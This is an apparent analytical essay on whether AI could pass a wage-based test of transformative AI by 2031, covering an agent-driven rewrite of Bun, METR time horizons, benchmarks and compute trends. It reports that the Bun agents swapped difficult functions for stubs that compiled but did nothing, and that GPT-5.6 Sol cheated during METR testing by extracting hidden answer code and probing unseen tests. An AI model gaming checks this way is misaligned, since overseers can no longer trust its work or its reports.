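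Agents rewrote Bun in Rust in 11 days, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so he was writing about his employer's product. But outsiders can check part of his account. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

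Sumner first talked to Claude for three hours about how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory and saved the answers in a second file. He tested the procedure on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

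None of the code worked at first. The compiler eventually listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed before moving on to the failing tests. Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks, don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked for the new code too. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

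Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a folder began to disrupt one another's work, so he changed the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem went away within hours. He also read much of the code alongside the original and confirmed that the tests were actually running before he accepted the result.

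The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that it replaced three engineer-years of work, so each engineer-year cost about $55,000, well below an American programmer's salary. Work like this would meet the wage test's condition on cost, but not its condition that AI work without human help.

Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, had not believed that the technology could manage such a port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he concedes that it did, but asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in a million lines of new code when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. His objection is a good one, as Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one of them, the agents left a temporary number in the code with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it, but it was never replaced and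 Bun failed on large projects. The objection is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler catches many of those whether or not a test covers them. However, about 4 per cent of the new code is in blocks where Rust relaxes its checks.

The port also suited agents unusually well, since the old program described exactly what the new one should do. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks that anyone repeating it would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many companies don't have all of these, and most jobs outside software have nothing like Bun's tests.

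### What is still missing

People who doubt that AGI is near tend to name the same few missing abilities. Each is a real difference between people and current systems, but a missing ability counts against the five-year claim only if valuable work depends on it. Karnofsky's wage test is a useful standard because it is based on whether AI can do the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016.

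Employees get better at a job by doing it, but a language model doesn't, because developers fix its parameters before release. Hassabis said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). To pass the wage test, a system would need some substitute for learning on the job, since much of the value of an experienced accountant or nurse comes from knowing how a particular firm or ward works. Written instructions are a partial substitute. Sumner's rule about workarounds changed the agents' behaviour within hours, but it didn't change the model, so a different customer's agents could have made the same mistake the next day. Written instructions also work better for rules and facts than for skills that people struggle to put into words, such as sensing that a client is unhappy.

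Long-term memory is a separate problem from improving with practice, since a system could have one without the other. Lawyers, doctors and managers need to recall why somebody made a decision months ago. Agents can store almost unlimited notes, but they have to save the right things and look them up at the right time. They failed to do this with the temporary number in Bun, where the reminder was in the code but no agent acted on it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a better system would, like the brain, store what is important instead of everything.

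Hassabis also criticises current systems as inconsistent. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he called this "jagged intelligence" at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. He said models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet could fail at elementary maths if a question was phrased a certain way. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he pointed out in the same conversation that human experts do not typically fail at the easy problems in their own field.

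Even when an AI rarely makes errors, a person has to check all its work if the errors are unpredictable. Suppose an AI handles 100 insurance claims and gets 96 right. If the four errors are always among the ten most complicated claims, a person can check those ten and leave the rest to the software. If the errors could be anywhere, somebody has to check all 100. To work without human help, the AI would need an error rate about as low as that of people, who also make mistakes with insurance claims. High test scores don't establish that an AI is this reliable. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who think AGI is already here have mistaken benchmark performance for flexibility in the real world.

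Planning over months matters much more for some jobs than others. A translator or payroll clerk mostly does tasks that take minutes or hours, while an architect or research director has to keep a project coherent for a year or more and change the plan when circumstances change. In February, Hassabis said that systems could plan in the short term but not over years as people do, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away*. The Bun agents worked for 11 days, which would have been remarkable a year earlier, but Sumner had divided the job into stages and decided when each was finished. METR's time horizons, now at least 16 hours for the best models, measure the length of single tasks and don't show whether a model can manage a project.

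Judgement is harder to assess. In many jobs no program can check whether the work is good, or the result comes too late to be useful for training. A teacher may not find out for years whether a lesson helped, and two competent lawyers can disagree about whether to settle a case. Reinforcement learning is weakest in these jobs because it needs a score. Developers can use people's ratings or another model's marks instead, but this can train a model to produce work that looks good to the marker. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Gergely quotes, thinks Fable excels at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions", a description that fits the Bun port exactly.

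There is some direct evidence that untidy work is harder for AI. METR rated its software tasks for "messiness", the features that make real work less orderly than a test. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Those results predate Fable, and today's models would surely do better. The finding is still a warning that scores on tidy tasks can overstate how well a system would do in an office.

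Hassabis sets a higher standard for judgement in science, where he thinks finding the right question is much harder than solving a problem somebody else has posed. An AI would need this ability to pass Karnofsky's scientist test. The wage test is easier to pass, because most paid work doesn't involve inventing research questions.

The gap is easiest to see in physical work. LeCun said in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, and he blamed this for the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* reports that an AI system needs millions of miles of simulated driving. LeCun's claim is too strong if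 it covers all related models, since the leading language models accept images and several laboratories have built versions that output robot movements. Hassabis told the Delhi summit that he expected significant breakthroughs in robotics within two to three years, driven by models that understand vision and the physical world. Even if he is right, a breakthrough in 2028 or 2029 would leave little time to make robots reliable and cheap enough for kitchens and building sites by 2031.

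AI might still pass the wage test without robots, but it would have to do very well at everything else. If desk work earned, hypothetically, 60 per cent of the world's wages, software would have to do more than five sixths of it to exceed half of the total. A weakness in planning or judgement that ruled out a fifth of desk work would then make it fail. AI with capable robots could pass with many more gaps.

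### Whether present methods can supply the rest

At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, Yann LeCun said that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He accepts that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that, at the same appearance, he said better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". His view may therefore be less absolute than the first quotation suggests. He also has a commercial interest in it, having raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, which is building an alternative.

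LeCun's argument is mainly about acting in the world. An agent that can't predict what its actions will do is choosing them badly and perhaps dangerously, he said in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), and he thinks almost no current agent can predict this. He wants to give machines a "world model", which can be written as

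next state = f(current state, imagined action)

where f is a function that the system learns from video, sound and other sensor data. A system with a good f could run through many sequences of actions in simulation and pick the one that ends closest to its goal before moving anything.

The Bun port provides some evidence for both sides. Its agents disrupted one another's work within two minutes because they had not predicted the consequences of their commands, as LeCun would expect. The port still succeeded, because in software an agent can often try something, look at the result and undo it, which makes foresight less important. Trial and error works much less well in surgery or demolition, where mistakes often can't be undone.

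Financial Express attributes another argument to LeCun, that a language model's errors accumulate because it produces one token at a time. If each step of a job is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without one is

pⁿ

An agent that is 99 per cent accurate per step has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. But an agent that checks its work can repair errors before they spread. If it caught and fixed 95 per cent of its errors, the error rate per step would fall from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps would be about 61 per cent. This is why the agents could write a million lines of code that did not work at first and still end up with a usable program. The argument about accumulating errors is much stronger for tasks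 where nobody can reliably check the work.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to headlines about the length of tasks that AI can do, because a model usually needs to succeed only half the time for a task to count. He argues that reliability has always been generative AI's main problem, and that a 50 per cent standard doesn't address it. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from code interpreters, automatic checks and other conventional software around the models, and that these help most in coding and mathematics.

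Marcus treats this as evidence against relying on scale alone, and he may well be right. But the five-year claim allows for any new method that develops from the present line of models, including a language model that uses a conventional program to check its work. His point about where such checks are available is a stronger objection to the claim, because most of the world's wages are for work that no program can check.

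Hassabis takes a position in between. In January he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026), and he told Kantrowitz that AGI probably still needed one or two breakthroughs in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he rejected LeCun's view that large models are a dead end. He was sure they would be a key component of AGI but did not know whether they would be the only one. If he still thinks those breakthroughs are needed, his October forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 means that he expects researchers to make them within about three years.

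Optimists reply that critics have been wrong about the limits of these systems many times before. A year before Hassabis spoke to Kantrowitz, people were asking whether progress was slowing because developers were running out of data. Hassabis said developers had since got more out of the existing designs and data than the doubters expected. Difficult mathematics looked out of reach until reasoning models managed it. Kelley thought the Bun port was beyond the technology, and Sumner did not expect it to work when he began.

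This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that language models will never do something, but a weaker reason to expect the remaining gaps to close by 2031. People remember the limits that models overcame more readily than the ones that remain, and models are still inconsistent after several generations. More importantly, the most impressive advances were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check millions of attempts. Judgement, long projects and physical work are still difficult largely because nobody can check attempts at them that easily on that scale, so success in mathematics is poor evidence about them.

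LeCun's argument from AI's track record has a similar weakness. He told the audience at Brown that AI has always been harder than people thought, and that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence. Under the five-year claim, society would already be changing by then, in 2031. Seventy years of disappointed forecasts are a reason for caution, but translating Bun was much easier than its creator expected.

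Both men are also talking about human-level intelligence, which is more than the wage test requires. A driverless taxi that works only in a few well-mapped cities can still do a taxi driver's job there, even though nearly every human driver could also drive elsewhere. Similarly, good notes may make up for a lack of continual learning in many office jobs, and short tasks don't require long-term planning. Inconsistency and poor judgement are harder to work around, because the usual remedy is to have a person check the output, which the wage test doesn't allow. If developers find a way to train models on work that no program can mark, present methods could plausibly be enough to pass the wage test. Otherwise, AI could become extraordinarily good at software and mathematics and still need supervision in most other well-paid work.

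## How fast measured capability is rising

Most measurements of AI progress use tasks that a computer can grade, mainly programming and mathematics. The most influential measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The best models' horizon at 50 per cent success rose from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. If the horizon kept growing at any of the rates METR has reported, AI would by 2030 complete about half of the software tasks that take a person a year. It is less clear how far that result would apply to other kinds of work.

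### How METR measures a time horizon

To time each task, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Training a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Training a robust image model takes about four hours.

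An AI agent then attempts each of the suite's 228 tasks six times. It usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

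P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half. METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same curve.

The 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimate for the model was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points imply a slope, k, of just under 0.6, and on that curve the model would still complete about 39 per cent of ten-hour tasks. Because the slope is gentle, a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer than its horizon.

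The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate the first group, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks belong to it.

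METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By that standard, the Bun port was a smaller feat than its three engineer-years suggest, because many agents could work on separate files at once.

### From minutes to hours in three years

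In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that update. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
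| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

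The January values are probably a little too high for the newer models. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR said in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, which could bring Opus 4.5 down to about 4 hours 16 minutes. The last two rows already include the correction.

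The confidence intervals matter more than the correction. To put bounds on a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

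Estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date. The paper that introduced the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* said that the pace had possibly risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. The January 2026 update gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

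The 89-day figure is the least reliable because it covers a short period and few models, and it depends heavily on METR's choice of tasks. The old suite gave 109 days for the same period. The seven-month figure is based on a longer record, but much of it is from before developers turned chatbots into agents. A rough check supports a figure close to four months, since going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours took about eight doublings in 36 months, or one every four and a half months.

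The switch to reasoning models may partly explain why measured capability has risen so fast recently. Developers initially spent little on reinforcement learning, so they could multiply that spending quickly. They can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

A further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

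### When the trend would reach a year of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

where H₀ is the horizon today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. To find out when the horizon reaches some target length H, the formula can be turned round:

t = d × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

A working year of 50 weeks at 40 hours a week is 2,000 hours. That is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon, or about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in about 28 months.

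The 80 per cent horizon is further from 2,000 hours. For Mythos Preview it is 3 hours 6 minutes, and it would have to double about 9.3 times to get there. The dates below are counted from March 2026, when METR tested the model.

| Doubling time | 2,000 hours at 50 per cent success | 2,000 hours at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months (late 2027) | 27 months (mid-2028) |
| 4 months | 28 months (mid-2028) | 37 months (spring 2029) |
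| 7 months | 49 months (spring 2030) | 65 months (August 2031) |

The doubling time affects the 50 per cent date more than uncertainty about the current horizon does. With a four-month doubling time, going from one end of Mythos Preview's interval (8.5 to 55 hours) to the other moves the date by about 11 months. Going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest moves it by 29 months.

All six dates fall before the end of 2031. But with an 80 per cent success rate and a seven-month doubling time, firms would have only about four months left to use such a system, far too little for large effects on the economy. With a four-month doubling time, they would have more than two and a half years. The arithmetic therefore favours the five-year claim if the trend continues and a year-long horizon on METR's tasks means that AI can do a year of ordinary work, but the second condition is much harder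 to defend.

### What the horizon leaves out

METR has the least evidence on the longest tasks, where the extrapolation begins. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and estimated how long the other 26 take. The Decoder reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, which is why METR calls measurements above that length unreliable.

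Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Timing three people on one 2,000-hour task would take a year even if they all started together, and would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled labour in a study described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR would need many such tasks to measure a year-long horizon with any confidence, so AI could reach that horizon without anyone being able to show that it had.

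Cheating by models has made the measurements less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

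Sol's horizon could be 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. Those values are about four and a half doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. METR endorsed none of the estimates and thought Sol was not far above the other leading models. The episode is also a warning about trusting such models with work that people can't check, because they may present a hidden answer as their own.

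METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin points to other differences that METR has acknowledged: no task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a real workplace it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the work was any good. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

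Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers. If these people were slower than typical experts, every task looks longer than it should. METR accepts that its times are probably too long, because its testers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, come to each task without the background knowledge an employee would have.

This weakness affects the trend less than it might seem to. If experienced employees would finish every task in half the time METR's testers took, the true horizons are half the published ones and a year-long horizon arrives one doubling later, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR had overestimated the time for long tasks by a larger factor than for short ones, and nobody can rule that out while METR has timed people on so few long tasks.

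The restriction to software is a bigger problem for the five-year claim. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it would need about 6.6 doublings to reach today's software level. That would take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven. Some professions could therefore be well within AI's reach by 2031 and others well beyond it, even if every horizon grew at the same rate.

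The benchmark is fair evidence that AI is getting better quickly at self-contained work, because its measure has risen from minutes to many hours in three years and other domains show similar trends. Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn "almost nothing" from it about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, but he is right that the units are misleading. "Sixteen hours" means two days of a newcomer's time on a well-specified, automatically marked problem, though it sounds like two days of a colleague's time.

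OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at only 46 per cent of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, whereas Mythos Preview's curve would suggest about 80 per cent at that length. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such results and extrapolations from METR's chart is growing.

METR has started to test judgement directly. Its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September (METR, 2026), used five difficult tasks instead of the 228-task suite. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested conceptual reasoning using a set of rated arguments. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored.

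Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The two judgments about evaluation design are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, there has been some progress, but nobody can express it as a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

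### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single suite of tasks can have peculiarities that distort a trend, so it helps to combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than doing well on an easy one. Since most models share some benchmarks with others, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

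The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is roughly 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024 and says the best score rose almost twice as fast afterwards.

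There is less evidence of a further acceleration since then. Epoch AI's trend has been 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's own index has accelerated more. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to a METR study described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

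The index is better for ranking models than for measuring how much more useful they have become. Its points come from a statistical model of test results and have no meaning outside it. A rise from 130 to 140 might turn a chatbot into a good programming assistant while a rise from 150 to 160 makes little difference to most offices, or the second rise might matter more. Steady growth in the index could therefore accompany slow, steady or explosive growth in what AI can do for an employer. It does support the second step of the five-year claim, because progress on tests shows no sign so far of levelling off.

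### Two benchmarks that models nearly finished

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and it then completed the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum to be ranked by the test.

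The two scores are not quite comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even experts have trouble writing tests at the edge of their field. Faulty problems may have caused some of the early failures, but the correction can't explain most of the rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

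The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts the player in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July.

The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls what the model sees and remembers between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing its context window.

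The 62.7 per cent score is the better one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, because both models then have similar software around them. The 99.9 per cent score is useful for judging what a company could build with Astra, since companies are free to use whatever software works best. The 37-point gap also shows how much an agent's memory can depend on software outside the model, which supports Marcus's suspicion about the role of conventional software.

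Saturation is good evidence that models can do tasks like those in the test. Models saturated Tier 4 in little more than a year, which is striking. But a saturated test can't show whether progress has since sped up or stopped. If two models score 98 per cent, one may be only just good enough while the other could handle far harder problems.

A high benchmark score can't show that a model has the broader ability the test was meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system learns in an unfamiliar situation. A system that scores 99.9 per cent has learned to handle small environments in which every action has a quick, visible result. It may still be poor at learning how a particular hospital ward works, where the consequences of a mistake may take weeks to appear and nobody explains them. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

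The rapid gains on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are nonetheless evidence against expecting progress to stall at the next test. Both benchmarks were designed specifically to be hard for AI, yet scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to a high level in about six months.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

Open problems avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI presented a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex tightens and spins faster and faster, until the speed grows without limit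 in a finite time, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on a related problem about the Euler equations, which took them about 50 hours. OpenAI then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They had a proof 88 hours later, after exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing roughly 130 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $1.3 million, a small sum for an AI company, though not for a mathematics department.

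Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. This makes a hidden gap in the reasoning very unlikely. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument.

When the proof was announced, nobody outside OpenAI had verified it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct. Their belief and a Lean proof are strong support, but they do not amount to formal acceptance by the institute.

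The result is somewhat less remarkable as a measure of independent research because people chose the question and had reason to think an answer was close. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that there were also rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

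On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which makes it less likely that the Navier–Stokes result came from a lucky choice of problem. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which are about as secure as that result if their formal statements are right. OpenAI warned that the other manuscripts could contain errors. Until mathematicians have read them, the total is better evidence of how fast the model can write papers than of how many theorems it has proved.

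An even larger claim came in November, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first Lean version reportedly ran to 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000. The first version was too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, so confidence in it would depend almost entirely on Lean. A newsletter alone is not enough evidence to treat such an important result as settled.

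Even a correct proof may have little practical effect for a while. Buckmaster thinks that understanding Navier–Stokes more deeply could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. Lean can confirm that the 166-page proof is valid, but so far the proof has not provided that understanding. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any insight from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

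## Whether money, chips, power and data can sustain the pace to 2031

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers probably can't keep that up until 2031, mainly because of the cost. But better methods seem to account for about half of recent progress, so slower growth in computing power would more likely delay transformative AI by months than prove the five-year claim wrong. A collapse in investment or a long deliberate halt would weaken the claim more.

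### Bigger computers and better methods

Researchers combine the two sources of growth in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company doubles the operations in a training run and finds methods that need a third as many for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

For physical training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much rougher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year, using the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They wrote a model's capability as

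C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They got an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly gain in efficiency is then e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

A small error in k makes a large difference to that answer, and only three model families, with four models each, had enough data to estimate it. Data from Meta's Llama 2 models gave an estimate of a fourfold gain, and data from its Llama 3.1 models gave a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

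On the central estimates, effective compute grows about thirtyfold a year. Each year, a fivefold increase in physical compute adds 0.27 to the capability score (0.168 × ln 5) and better methods add 0.30, which together roughly match the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues observed. So if training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, capability would still rise at a little over half its present speed. Under the formula linking their score to METR's time horizon, the horizon would double about every seven and a half months instead of every four. AI would then reach 50 per cent success on year-long software tasks around mid-2030 instead of mid-2028. This projection is probably too optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

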